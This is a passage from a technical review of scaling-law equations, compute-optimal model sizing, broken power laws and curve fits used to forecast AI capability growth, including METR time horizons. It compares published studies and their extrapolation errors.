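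This doesn't happen on the Muennighoff, Gadre and Porian grids, where the bootstrap ranges of these two forms overlap, partly because of noise. The Gadre grid has only 35 runs, four of them held out, and Bryant and Liu draw no conclusions from narrow margins there. On the Muennighoff grid, repeated runs of the same configuration mostly agree closely, but in three configurations their losses differ by 0.17 to 0.36. Bryant and Liu judge this spread, measured in loss rather than log loss, to be the same size as the equations' hold-out errors on that grid.

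Bryant and Liu ran a second test that held out the runs with the most distinct data instead of the most compute. Across both tests, their saturating form had the lowest median error in 16 of 18 comparisons. One exception was TinyStories in the table, where Muennighoff's equation had less than half the saturating form's error and beat it in 94% of paired refits. The plain Chinchilla form also did better there. The other exception was MNIST in the second test, where the Chinchilla form's error was 0.124 and the saturating form's was 0.137. Both exceptions were on data sets that Bryant and Liu had built themselves, with heavy repetition of data, which their equation was designed to handle.

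### Who fits the curve, and to which runs

Researchers usually find that their own equation predicts best. This can happen without cheating, because they propose a new equation after seeing an old one fail on their runs, and then test it on similar runs. The table has signs of this even among the losing forms. With the saturating form excluded, Muennighoff's equation did best on Muennighoff's data and Farseer's did best on Farseer's data. On MNIST, which has nothing in common with the runs behind the Farseer equation, that equation's predictions were off by a factor of almost four.

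Videau and colleagues had a better reason than most to change the equation. If the loss is a sum of separate terms for parameters and data, its mixed second derivative, ∂²L/∂N∂D, must be zero whatever power laws those terms follow. They estimated this derivative on the Farseer grid by fitting small local polynomials, without assuming a scaling law. It was nonzero across the whole grid and mostly negative, so increasing both inputs generally lowers the loss by more than the sum of the gains from increasing each alone. Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by taking differences between neighbouring runs. The additive assumption is therefore wrong for this grid, whichever replacement is best.

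To test the replacement, Videau's team sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups by their ratio of tokens to parameters, from 1.8 to 158. They held out the eight runs that used the most compute in each group, 112 in all, and fitted every equation once to the rest. The mean error was 0.60% for Skaling, 0.80% for Farseer's equation and 2.34% for the Chinchilla form. The Chinchilla form's error was largest, at 3.47%, for ratios between 10 and 40, where developers looking for the most efficient use of compute would be most likely to rely on it. In that range, a simple power law with a floor, fitted separately to each ratio, had an error of 0.77%, compared with 0.88% for Skaling. A forecaster who plans to keep the ratio fixed may therefore not need a joint equation.

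On three large runs from the Meta team's own grid, Skaling's error was 0.70% and the Chinchilla form's was 5.17%, but this advantage shrinks on other runs. On the original Chinchilla data, k is 0.77 instead of about 0.4, which is closer to the additive case. Skaling's error for the largest models in that data was 1.28%, against 1.16% for the Chinchilla form, a difference well within the variation between refits. On seven large Farseer runs beyond the rest of the grid, Skaling's error was 2.31% and the Chinchilla form's was 2.46%. With the fitted constants, Skaling's loss forecast for a 25-billion-parameter model trained on 150 billion tokens is about 5% below the Chinchilla form's, so the similar errors suggest that Skaling's forecasts were too low and the Chinchilla form's too high.

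These differences may come partly from how the models were trained. Videau's team warns that poorly chosen learning rates and batch sizes can change the apparent interaction between model size and the amount of training data. Some apparent evidence for an equation could therefore reflect how well the runs were tuned.

Whether Farseer's equation or the Chinchilla form predicts better can also depend on who fits them. Li and colleagues used Farseer's equation to predict six runs outside their fitted grid, including one with 25.1 billion parameters. Its mean error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla form. In Bryant and Liu's table, Farseer's equation is also better on this grid. But when Videau's team held out the largest models, Farseer's equation had an error of 2.37% and the Chinchilla form 1.48%. When they held out the longest training runs, the errors were 4.13% and 1.98%.

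They fitted fewer runs than Li's team and used a general-purpose optimizer instead of Li's step-by-step procedure. When they also tried Li's procedure, its errors mostly fell within the spread of their own fits, though it did much better on the longest runs and matched Skaling there. Nine constants are hard to estimate. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spend Less, Fit Better* that a single equation can have several locally best fits that match the pilot runs but extrapolate differently. They split the expected squared error at the target into the uncertainty within each fit and the disagreement between fits, much like the division of variance between equations described earlier. An unlucky choice among such fits can make an equation look worse than it is, and researchers comparing two equations can't distinguish this from a fault in the equation's form unless they search thoroughly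 for the best fit of each.

Nobody has yet shown whether Skaling or the saturating form, the two newest equations, extrapolates better. Bryant and Liu did not test Skaling, and Videau's team did not test the saturating form.

### A short step beyond the data

All of these tests stay close to the fitted range. Holding out the highest-compute tenth of a grid tests only a modest extrapolation. The seven large Farseer runs, which Bryant and Liu use as a "far extrapolation" test, lie 1.7 to 5.4 times beyond the grid. By comparison, Llama 3 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, about 2,900 times as many as the largest run in the Chinchilla data and more than 9,000 times as many as the largest in the Farseer grid. The hold-out runs also use the same recipe as the fitted runs, whereas a developer planning a much larger model will usually have changed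 something.

Accuracy over a short extrapolation is useful evidence for a forecast over a similar distance. It can also rule out equations that are already going wrong, as the additive form appears to be on the Farseer grid. It is much weaker evidence for forecasts far beyond the tested range. For example, the constants in Farseer's fitted equation imply that if the amount of training data stays fixed and the model keeps growing, the loss approaches about 0.002 bits per character. A model of unlimited size would then predict text almost perfectly, however little it had read. The equation still reached 0.50% error on Li's large runs, because none of those runs tests that limit.

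The choice of curve matters even though the errors in these tests are small, because an error too small to see on a chart can still affect whether a larger run looks worth paying for. A 2% error on a loss of 2 is 0.04. Under the Chinchilla fit in the earlier table, that is most of the difference in loss between a trillion-parameter model and an unlimited one.

### A parabola can shift the best model size

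Developers often care more about how large a model to train with a given compute budget than about its loss. The usual method, the second approach introduced by Hoffmann's team, estimates this size without fitting a full scaling law. For each of several compute budgets, researchers train models of different sizes, giving the smaller ones more data so that every run uses the same compute. They plot loss against the log of model size, fit a parabola to the points and take its lowest point as the best size. They then plot the best sizes against compute on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it to forecast the best size for a larger budget.

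The parabola is a local approximation that matches almost any smooth curve near its lowest point. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, tested the parabolic fit on noise-free artificial losses generated from the Chinchilla form. The method recovered the best allocation exactly when the exponents for parameters and data were equal, but was biased when they differed.

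A short calculation shows why. Let n be the natural log of model size, measured from the true best size. Along a fixed budget, the excess loss under the Chinchilla form is proportional to

b e^(-an) + a e^(bn)

When a and b differ, one side of this curve is steeper than the other. A parabola is symmetric, so its lowest point shifts when it is fitted to the curve. If the sizes are spread evenly from −w to w, a least-squares fit shifts the lowest point by roughly −(b − a)w²/10. With a = 0.3, b = 0.5 and sizes ranging from ten times too small to ten times too large, the estimated best size is about 10% too small.

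If the spread of tested sizes is the same at every budget, the shift is the same too. The estimated best sizes then lie on a straight line that is slightly too low. Because they have no residuals around that line, an interval computed from it would have zero width despite the error. If the tested sizes drift away from the true best size as budgets grow, the slope is also wrong, and the error increases with extrapolation.

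Czech and colleagues also read the points off Meta's published chart for Llama 3 and repeated both kinds of fit. At the compute budget of the 405-billion-parameter model, the parabola method gave about 60% more training tokens, and a correspondingly smaller model, than a direct fit of the Chinchilla form. Loss changes slowly around the best model size, so the effect on the compute needed was much smaller. They estimate that a better allocation would have reached the same loss with 6.5% less compute, worth $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million.

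Most of the disagreement on the Llama 3 data disappeared once the researchers removed budgets whose runs were badly centred or whose curves were too flat to locate a minimum. Unequal exponents were not the main cause, because those fitted to the Llama 3 data are nearly equal. On the Chinchilla data, similar filtering reduced the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%. In simulations of two models that handle images or audio as well as text, where the exponents differ much more, the waste was 8% and 10%.

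These figures are calculated as if the directly fitted Chinchilla surface were correct, so they measure only the error added by the parabola. A different equation could give a different best size. For the Farseer grid, Li and colleagues predict that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises steadily with compute. They point out that recent large models use higher ratios, but developers often deliberately train small and medium models on extra data for reasons other than getting the lowest loss from their training compute. Videau and colleagues found that the best ratio falls with compute on the same grid, both under Skaling and under two estimates that assume no scaling law. Extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 operations, their Chinchilla fit gives a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter, while Skaling and the other two estimates give 20 to 40. On the Meta team's own grid, however, Skaling's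 fitted exponents imply that the best ratio rises with compute.

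## Can a bend in a scaling curve be forecast before it appears?

Most of the equations compared so far describe a loss that falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Real curves can also stay flat and then drop, or turn upwards for a while. Researchers understand many of the causes, but they can't always use them to predict the scale at which a given curve will bend.

### What bends a curve

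A model that is still guessing at random may not visibly improve with a little more training. In the sparse parity task, the input is a string of 40 bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among four particular bits is odd or even. A small network makes no observable progress on this task for the first few hundred training steps, as Caballero, Jaini and colleagues note in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), and then its loss drops.

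At the other end, the loss approaches its floor and the curve flattens, as in the earlier four-run example, even though nothing about the training has changed.

Running out of fresh data also bends the curve. A developer with 100 billion distinct tokens has to start repeating them once training passes that number. Repeated text helps less than new text, and with enough repetition the model overfits, meaning it memorises its training data and its loss on other text rises.

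On some scaling curves, performance gets worse and then recovers, a pattern researchers call double descent. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) analyses published runs of translation models in which the test loss falls, rises and falls again as the models get wider.

Benchmark scores can bend because of how they are calculated. Suppose a model has to add two numbers whose sum has five digits, and it gets credit only if all five are right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it scores 3%. At 90% per digit it scores 59%, and at 99% it scores 95%. The score stays near zero through much of the improvement, rises steeply and then levels off below 100%.

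### The broken neural scaling law

Caballero and colleagues proposed one equation for all of these shapes:

y = a + b x^(-c₀) · Π [ 1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i) ]^(-c_i f_i)

Here y is the loss, error rate or other measure of performance, x is the quantity being scaled, and Π multiplies together the brackets for all the breaks. With no breaks, the equation is a power law with a floor. The constant a is the floor, b sets the height of the curve, and y − a begins as a straight line with slope −c₀ on logarithmic axes. A curve that starts at random guessing has c₀ = 0.

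Each break adds three constants. The first, d_i, is the scale around which the slope changes. The second, c_i, sets the change in slope, so the slope after one break is −(c₀ + c₁). A positive c₁ makes the curve steeper, a negative one makes it shallower, and one below −c₀ makes it turn upwards. The third, f_i, sets how sharp the break is, and smaller values make it sharper. The middle 80% of the change in slope takes place over a factor of 81^(f_i) in scale, which is 81 when f_i = 1, 9 when f_i = 0.5 and about 1.6 when f_i = 0.1.

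The curve therefore has three constants plus three for every break, so a curve with one break has six. Double descent needs two breaks, because the curve falls, rises and falls again, so describing how performance varies with a single input takes nine constants. The four runs in the earlier example would be too few to fit even one break.

### A break at the edge of the data

The number of constants matters most when a break lies close to the largest run. Suppose the floor is zero, the starting slope is −0.10, and the largest run has scale X. The straight line through the smaller runs predicts a loss of 2.00 at X, but the measured loss is 2.03. The table shows three breaks that would produce this difference, all with f = 0.5.

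| Position of the break | Slope after it | Loss at X/10 | Loss at X | Forecast at 1,000X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | −0.10 | 2.52 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| X/3 | −0.085 | 2.52 | 2.03 | 1.13 |
| X | −0.05 | 2.52 | 2.03 | 1.42 |
| 1.55X | 0 | 2.52 | 2.03 | 1.91 |

The three broken curves agree exactly at X and differ by at most 0.04% at X/10, but their forecasts range from 1.13 to 1.91. A small change of slope that has already happened looks the same as a large one that is just beginning. With run-to-run noise of 1%, the analyst can't rule out the straight line, because the largest run is only 1.7% above it.

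Repeating the largest run would show whether there is a break, but not which one, because all three curves pass through the same point there. Using runs at X/10 to tell the first two curves apart would take thousands of repeats. A single run at 10X would be far more useful, because the three curves predict losses of 1.67, 1.78 and 1.92 there. The example is also easier than a real forecast, where the analyst doesn't know the sharpness or the floor and has to estimate both from the same runs.

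### Extrapolation results

Caballero and colleagues tested their broken law on a benchmark of scaling curves that Alabdulmohsin's team had released. They fitted it and other equations to the smaller scales of each curve, then predicted the larger ones. The broken law had the lowest error on 50 of the 72 image-classification curves, and the next best equation, M4, on 10. On the 20 language curves, the broken law was best on 15. The differences were sometimes large. For one image model tested on ImageNet with ten examples per class, the broken law was off by 0.7%, M4 by 3.1% and a power law with a floor by 12.7%.

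On language-model loss, the broken law had little room to improve on a power law with a floor. Across five model sizes, the power law with a floor had errors of 0.03% to 0.17%, and the broken law had errors of 0.04% to 0.10%. The power law with a floor was more accurate for the smallest model. The broken law's extra flexibility also increased the error on some of the image curves. In one case it was off by about 19%, while a plain power law was off by 8%.

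These win rates come from the team that proposed the equation. In Bryant and Liu's hold-out tests, a smoothly broken power law did poorly on most of the language-model grids.

The 2022 paper also reports accurate forecasts at more than ten times the largest fitted scale, and in one set of results at more than 100,000 times. These are the best evidence that a flexible curve can sometimes predict far ahead, but some of the long forecasts are selected examples. For the language model GPT-3, the paper uses results at eight model sizes, fitting the curve to the seven smallest and predicting the largest. Because the curve has six constants, fitting it to seven points leaves one degree of freedom. The paper shows tasks on which seven points were enough and explains that on many others the results varied too much between runs.

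An analyst also has to choose the number of breaks. Caballero and colleagues suggest holding out the largest few of the points available for fitting, fitting curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keeping the number that best predicts the held-out points. An analyst can use the same method to decide whether to discard early data. Points before a sharp break are often useless for predicting what comes after it, although they help when only one or two points lie beyond the break. Progress in AI capability has been faster since 2024, so forecasters who extrapolate it over time also have to decide how much of the earlier data to use.

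### The limit in four-digit addition

Caballero and colleagues looked for the point where their own method fails. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples. They averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size, which removed most of the noise. The curve has a sharp break at about 415 examples, after which performance improves much faster.

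The broken law predicted the rest of this curve accurately only when the fitted data included points at 720 examples or more, about 1.7 times the number at the break. To test whether noise was to blame, the team generated noise-free points from the fitted equation. They still needed points at 415 examples or more, so even averaging away all the noise would only lower the requirement to the break itself.

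A gradual break affects the data well before its midpoint, but the early effect of a sharp break is too small for a fitting program to use. Below a break, the bracket in the equation differs from 1 by (x/d)^(1/f). At half the break's scale, this difference is 0.25 when f = 0.5, about 0.001 when f = 0.1 and about one millionth when f = 0.05. The effect on the loss is even smaller, because the bracket's exponent, c·f, is usually well below 1.

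Caballero and colleagues conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past another break if it is sufficiently sharp and lies far enough beyond the largest run. This does not rule out forecasting past breaks that are gradual or close to the data. It also means that a successful forecast past one break does not show that the curve has no others.

### Several inputs at once

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, which shares three of its four authors with the 2022 paper, extends the equation to several inputs, such as model size, training steps, the amount of distinct data and the learning rate. Its outer structure is

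L = E + 1 / [ 1/(G + O) + 1/M ]

E is the floor. G is the part of the loss that ordinary learning reduces, and O is the part that overfitting adds, which matters once training makes more than one pass over the data. M limits how bad the score can get. It is finite for an error rate but infinite for loss, so its term disappears for loss. G and O are built from broken power laws in all the inputs together, plus separate terms for a shortage of any one input. G also includes the damage from settings such as too high a learning rate.

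When a scaling curve has several inputs, the position of a break in one input depends on the others. For model size N and data D, the break occurs where N^p · D^q equals a constant. If p and q are equal, a model ten times larger reaches the break with a tenth of the data. This could help a forecaster a great deal, because small models trained on a lot of data can cross the break at low training cost. The fitted equation then gives the break's position for larger models trained on less data. This forecast assumes that the break follows the same equation for those larger models.

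The team compared the unified equation with two published ones, the Chinchilla form and Muennighoff's, and with three simplified versions of itself. The unified equation had the lowest hold-out error on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. One of the simplified versions had the lowest error on each of the other tasks. On the original Chinchilla runs, the unified equation had an error of 0.4%, against 1.7% for the Chinchilla form. On Muennighoff's runs, which repeat data heavily, its error was 0.8%, against 6.2% for Muennighoff's own equation.

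The image results are a weaker comparison than they look, because Muennighoff's equation describes the loss of language models and has no upper limit, while the image tasks measure error rates, which do have one. On the image tasks with two inputs, its errors were between 0.22 and 1.05 in log units, large enough to show mainly that the equation was unsuited to these tasks. The tests did not include Skaling, Farseer's equation or Bryant and Liu's saturating form.

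The comparison with the simplified versions is more informative. Caballero and colleagues prove that all of them, given enough breaks, can approximate the same relations as closely as desired. The full equation still predicted better in most cases, which they attribute to its structure, such as the way it adds overfitting to the ordinary loss. An equation that can fit anything doesn't necessarily extrapolate well, because it also needs correct assumptions about what happens outside the data. Structural uncertainty comes from these assumptions.

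On the sparse parity task, the new equation predicted the later drop in loss despite the flat start, using averages of more than 100 runs. But it has the same kind of limit as the old equation. In a noiseless simulation, it could extrapolate past a break only if the fitted points came close enough to that break. Distance to the break is measured from the region that the points enclose, so a forecaster can get closer by increasing any of the inputs.

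### Benchmark scores

Developers usually care more about what a model can do than about its loss. To forecast a benchmark score, they often predict the loss first and then convert it into a score with a second fitted curve. One common choice, from Samir Gadre and colleagues, is

error rate = ε − k exp(−γL)

where L is the loss on some validation text, a body of text kept out of training. As the loss falls, the error rate falls smoothly from near ε, which is often close to the rate for random guessing.

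Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks in Gadre's study to see how often this works. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- inverse, where performance gets worse as the loss improves;
- nonmonotonic, where it switches between rising and falling;
- noisy, where it improves but varies widely around the trend;
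- trendless, where it is flat or too noisy to show a trend;
- breakthrough, where it stays flat, rises abruptly and then levels off.

The researchers sorted the curves by eye rather than by formal criteria so that the result would not depend on one equation. Others might group some tasks differently. Among the other 61% of tasks, only the nonmonotonic and breakthrough groups have curves that clearly bend, so 61% is not the share of tasks whose curves have a break. An inverse trend can be straight, and a noisy task might look predictable with more test questions or training runs. Still, the study shows that a forecaster can't assume the simple form for a new task, even a well-known one.

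Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text can change which training data looks better. Gadre's team had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader collection. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the two groups' scores follow the same curve when plotted against loss on C4. When the same scores are plotted against loss on computer code, the C4 models appear much better for a given loss. One likely reason is that RedPajama contains far more code, which lowers its models' loss on code without helping them on HellaSwag.

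Changing the task can also reverse the comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models look better than the C4 models when the loss is measured on C4, but worse when it is measured on code.

Differences in experimental setup can change the shape of a curve. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of Ian Magnusson's team on tasks both had used. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. The two teams used different architectures and question formats, and Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson's results because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend was visible in Gadre's results, which covered a wider range. A bend found in one setup may therefore be absent from another,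 and a curve may look flat only because the range of loss was too narrow.

More flexible curves have not clearly solved the problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* compared a broken law with a logistic curve, a simple S-shape, for converting loss into accuracy. The broken law had the lower error on four of ten well-known benchmarks, and the average errors across all ten were almost identical, at about 3.5 percentage points. Both curves used the true future loss as input, so the comparison tested the conversion, not whether either curve could predict the scale at which a break would occur.

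### When a forecaster can anticipate a bend

The case for flexible curves is strongest when the break is already in the data. A power law fitted across a break averages the two slopes and will probably match neither. A broken power law can separate them, which removes one source of structural error. However, its interval is wider because more constants have to be estimated from the same runs, as happened when a floor was added to the earlier example.

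Forecasters can also anticipate some bends from information outside the curve. They know how much distinct data they have and therefore when repetition will begin, and they can measure how much repetition hurts by running smaller experiments with repeated data. They also know that accuracy can't exceed 100%. In the addition example, they could track the share of correct digits, which improves steadily while the score for whole answers is still close to zero. Lourie and colleagues note that changing the metric in this way removes some apparent breakthroughs but that others remain abrupt.

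None of this helps with a sharp break that has an unknown cause and lies well beyond the data. In the broken law, the bracket for such a break is almost exactly 1 at every fitted run, so the data fit equally well whether the break is at 100 or 10,000 times the largest run, and whether the curve then gets steeper or goes flat. If an analyst includes the break in the equation, the fit gives no useful estimate of the break's constants. Leaving it out gives a stable fit and a reasonable-looking interval, but that interval is calculated as if there were no break.

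A hold-out test used to choose the number of breaks can detect only breaks that affect the points it uses, so it can't rule out a break far beyond them. If the analyst chooses the number of breaks again in each bootstrap resample, the interval will include some uncertainty about breaks within the data, but none about breaks far beyond it.

To allow for unseen breaks, the forecaster has to assume how often they occur. Suppose that breaks large enough to ruin a forecast occur at random, on average once per ten orders of magnitude of scale. The chance of at least one in the next three orders of magnitude is then 1 − e^(-0.3), or about 26%. If an interval contains 90% of outcomes when there is no break and none when there is one, its actual coverage is 67%. If breaks are half as frequent, coverage is 77%.

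The rate in this example is invented. Estimating a real one would require a large collection of other curves, each followed over many factors of ten. The artificial curves that Lee and colleagues use for training include breaks, but their designers choose how often the breaks occur. Lourie's 46 tasks show that irregular curves are common on benchmarks, but they don't give a rate per factor of ten, and some of the irregular shapes depend on the setup. For language model loss, the small errors of the power law with a floor suggest that large breaks are rarer, at least within the tested range.

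## How much do forecasts of AI capability over time depend on the assumed trend?

Forecasts of AI capability over time plot capability against date instead of compute. Developers change how they build models with almost every release, so forecasters have to assume that improvements will keep arriving in some regular pattern. The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that rates AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. METR fits two curves, and either could have the wrong form. The first relates a model's success rate to the length of the task, and the second relates the resulting measure of capability to the model's release date.

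### How METR estimates a time horizon

The suite that METR used from January to November 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second, and the longest takes between 20 and 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals as they attempt the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

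METR assumes that the chance of success p falls with task length t along a logistic curve:

p = 1 / [ 1 + (t/h)^β ]

The constant h is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and METR calls it the 50% time horizon. It measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the AI runs. The other constant, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

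Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes according to METR's figures, which implies a shallow curve with a β of about 0.6. The curve predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks and still 37% on 30-hour tasks, so the suite has no tasks long enough to show where this model reliably fails.

To compute the confidence interval, METR resamples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refits a logistic curve each time. Bootstraps of scaling laws likewise keep the same functional form in every refit.

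The second curve is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons:

log h = a + b × (release date)

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means the time horizon doubles at regular intervals. In March 2025, METR reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR (2026) reports a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024.

### Why the past fits several trends

A hypothetical case shows that even a small curve in the past trend can make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose that the horizon has doubled every four months for two years and the trend line is at 10 hours today. Two other trends add or subtract a small quadratic term, 0.5(t² − 1/3) doublings, where t is the number of years from the middle of the data. A least-squares line through evenly spaced points is the same for all three trends.

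| Date | Bends down | Straight line | Bends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 7.4 minutes | 9.4 minutes | 11.8 minutes |
| One year ago | 84 minutes | 75 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Today | 7.9 hours | 10 hours | 12.6 hours |
| In six months | 15 hours | 28 hours | 55 hours |
| In one year | 22 hours | 80 hours | 285 hours |
| In two years | 32 hours | 640 hours | 12,900 hours |

Within the data, both bent trends stay within 26% of the straight line. METR's intervals for single horizons often extend a factor of two in both directions, so a handful of models would not be enough to detect the bend. But the upper trend reaches 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in 10 months, while the straight line takes 16. The lower trend never reaches it, because it peaks at 32 hours.

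### Four trajectories fitted to METR's results

METR's real data also leave the choice of curve open. In February 2026 an independent analyst used METR's task results for models up to GPT-5.2 to fit four trajectories of ability against release date: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. The Bayesian analysis estimated the difficulty of every task and the ability of every AI together, so uncertainty about individual time horizons carried through to the trend. The straight line corresponds to METR's exponential growth in the time horizon, and the fitted quadratic and power law both imply faster growth than that.

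The four trajectories fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Their expected log predictive density, a standard score for predicting left-out results, differed by at most about six points. Their Brier scores, which average the squared error of the predicted success probabilities, were all 0.067. The curve that levels off almost never reached month-long tasks, while the other three eventually cross any threshold. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, a level some forecasters associate with fully automated coding, the exponential trend reached 80% success about 1.7 years later than an equal mix of the two faster trends.

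The near-tie in scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because each AI in the analysis has its own ability term, which can depart from the trend. An AI's other results therefore predict a left-out task fairly well whichever trend the analyst assumes, so this kind of score can't distinguish well between the trends. Leaving out all the results of the latest AIs would be a harder test.

A METR researcher objected that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the four trajectories would fit the earlier years badly. When the analyst added the older models, the gap between the scores narrowed to within about three points, but any single smooth trend fit poorly around the point where progress had visibly sped up.

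### A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025

A levelling-off curve was also the choice of Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They took the horizons of 15 models that were state of the art on release, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid:

h = γ / [ 1 + exp(−(δ₁d + δ₂)) ]

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The inflection, after which the horizon gains fewer hours each year, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had fitted a sigmoid in its original paper and found an inflection far in the future. The curve keeps rising after the inflection, but its ceiling is twice the height it had reached on that date.

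The result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised the squared error of the raw horizons, whereas METR fits its line to their logarithms. GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds. On the raw scale, a curve that gives it four minutes, eight times too long, is penalised as much as one that misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by 2.6%. The last few models therefore determine the shape of the sigmoid, and the first several years have little effect on it. On the logarithmic scale, an eightfold miss is penalised equally whether the horizon is short or long.

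The choice of error measure also favours the sigmoid when the fits are compared. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the sigmoid was fitted to minimise this error and has an extra constant. A single miss of 71 minutes on one recent model would account for all of METR's figure. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted. They say their aim is to show that existing forecasts are fragile, and they accept that continued exponential growth is plausible. *Position*, a later version of the paper, makes the firmer claim in its title that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, but it repeats the disclaimer about forecasting.

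The published figures limit how high the curve's ceiling can be. With horizons in minutes, a mean squared error of 27 over 15 models means that the curve misses none of them by more than about 20 minutes. Its value for GPT-5, released in August 2025, is therefore at most about 157 minutes, and its value at the June inflection is lower. The ceiling is twice the value at the inflection, so it must be below about 5¼ hours. METR has since changed its task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so a fair limit on the new scale is a little over 8 hours.

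Measurements of later models are imprecise, but together they make a ceiling of 8 hours hard to defend. GPT-5.2 was still below it at about 6 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, although its interval starts at 5. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached about 16 hours. Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this last figure is for 50% success on software tasks only, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it was using.

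METR extended the suite in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes far longer tasks, and growth on some capabilities is still exponential.

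### A second forecast that stayed close to METR's until July 2026

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate curve, and the models of early 2026 are a much weaker test of it. It splits capability into two parts that multiply each other:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without extended reasoning. "Reasoning" is the gain from training it to work through a problem step by step, as OpenAI first did with o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid, with fitted inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's November update is evidence against a plateau starting in summer 2026, but a few months of results can't rule out a gentler slowdown.

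Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several sigmoids, with their inflection points spaced out in time, grows exponentially at first, then at a falling rate, and finally levels off. Each component that has not yet levelled off contributes to the overall growth rate, so the rate drops as components level off. If developers keep adding new components, growth can look exponential indefinitely. Under this model, a forecaster who extends METR's line assumes that further advances as large as reasoning will arrive on time, and past horizons provide no direct evidence about whether they will.

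METR rejects the logistic trend because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that when only the left side of a sigmoid is visible, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. This instability is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, including the one in Ge's fit, but it is weak evidence that no ceiling is near, since an exponential and a sigmoid look alike until the sigmoid begins to bend. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Astral Codex Ten's reply to people who expect AI progress to level off, agrees that no process can keep growing forever, but that fact doesn't help a forecaster predict when growth will stop.

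### Eight curves tested on later models

A more demanding way to compare curves is to fit each one to the models available at some date and score its forecasts of later models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, did this with eight curves and four measures of capability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). In the table, y is the capability score (for METR's data, the logarithm of the horizon) and t is time in years.

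| Curve | Equation | Implied growth of METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant doubling time |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Two constant doubling times |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Doubling time changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Doubling time shortens slowly |
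| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Doublings per year rise steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Doublings per year rise at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + b e^(ct) | Doublings per year grow exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite horizon at time t₀ |

Epoch first fitted all eight curves to a minimum set of early models, which for METR's data were those up to January 2024. It measured each curve's errors on every later model, then added the next model to the fitted set and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the six months after the last fitted model, a period Epoch chose in advance.

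The reasoning split did best on three of the four measures: METR's horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no external tools. The speed-up may be limited to the kinds of task developers have trained for. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

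Epoch then tested these rankings by dropping single models, or short stretches of the daily data, and checking whether a different curve ranked first. On each of the three measures that showed acceleration, several faster-than-linear curves still performed almost as well as the best one, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The results therefore support a speed-up, but they are compatible with both a constant, faster rate and a rate that keeps rising, which lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

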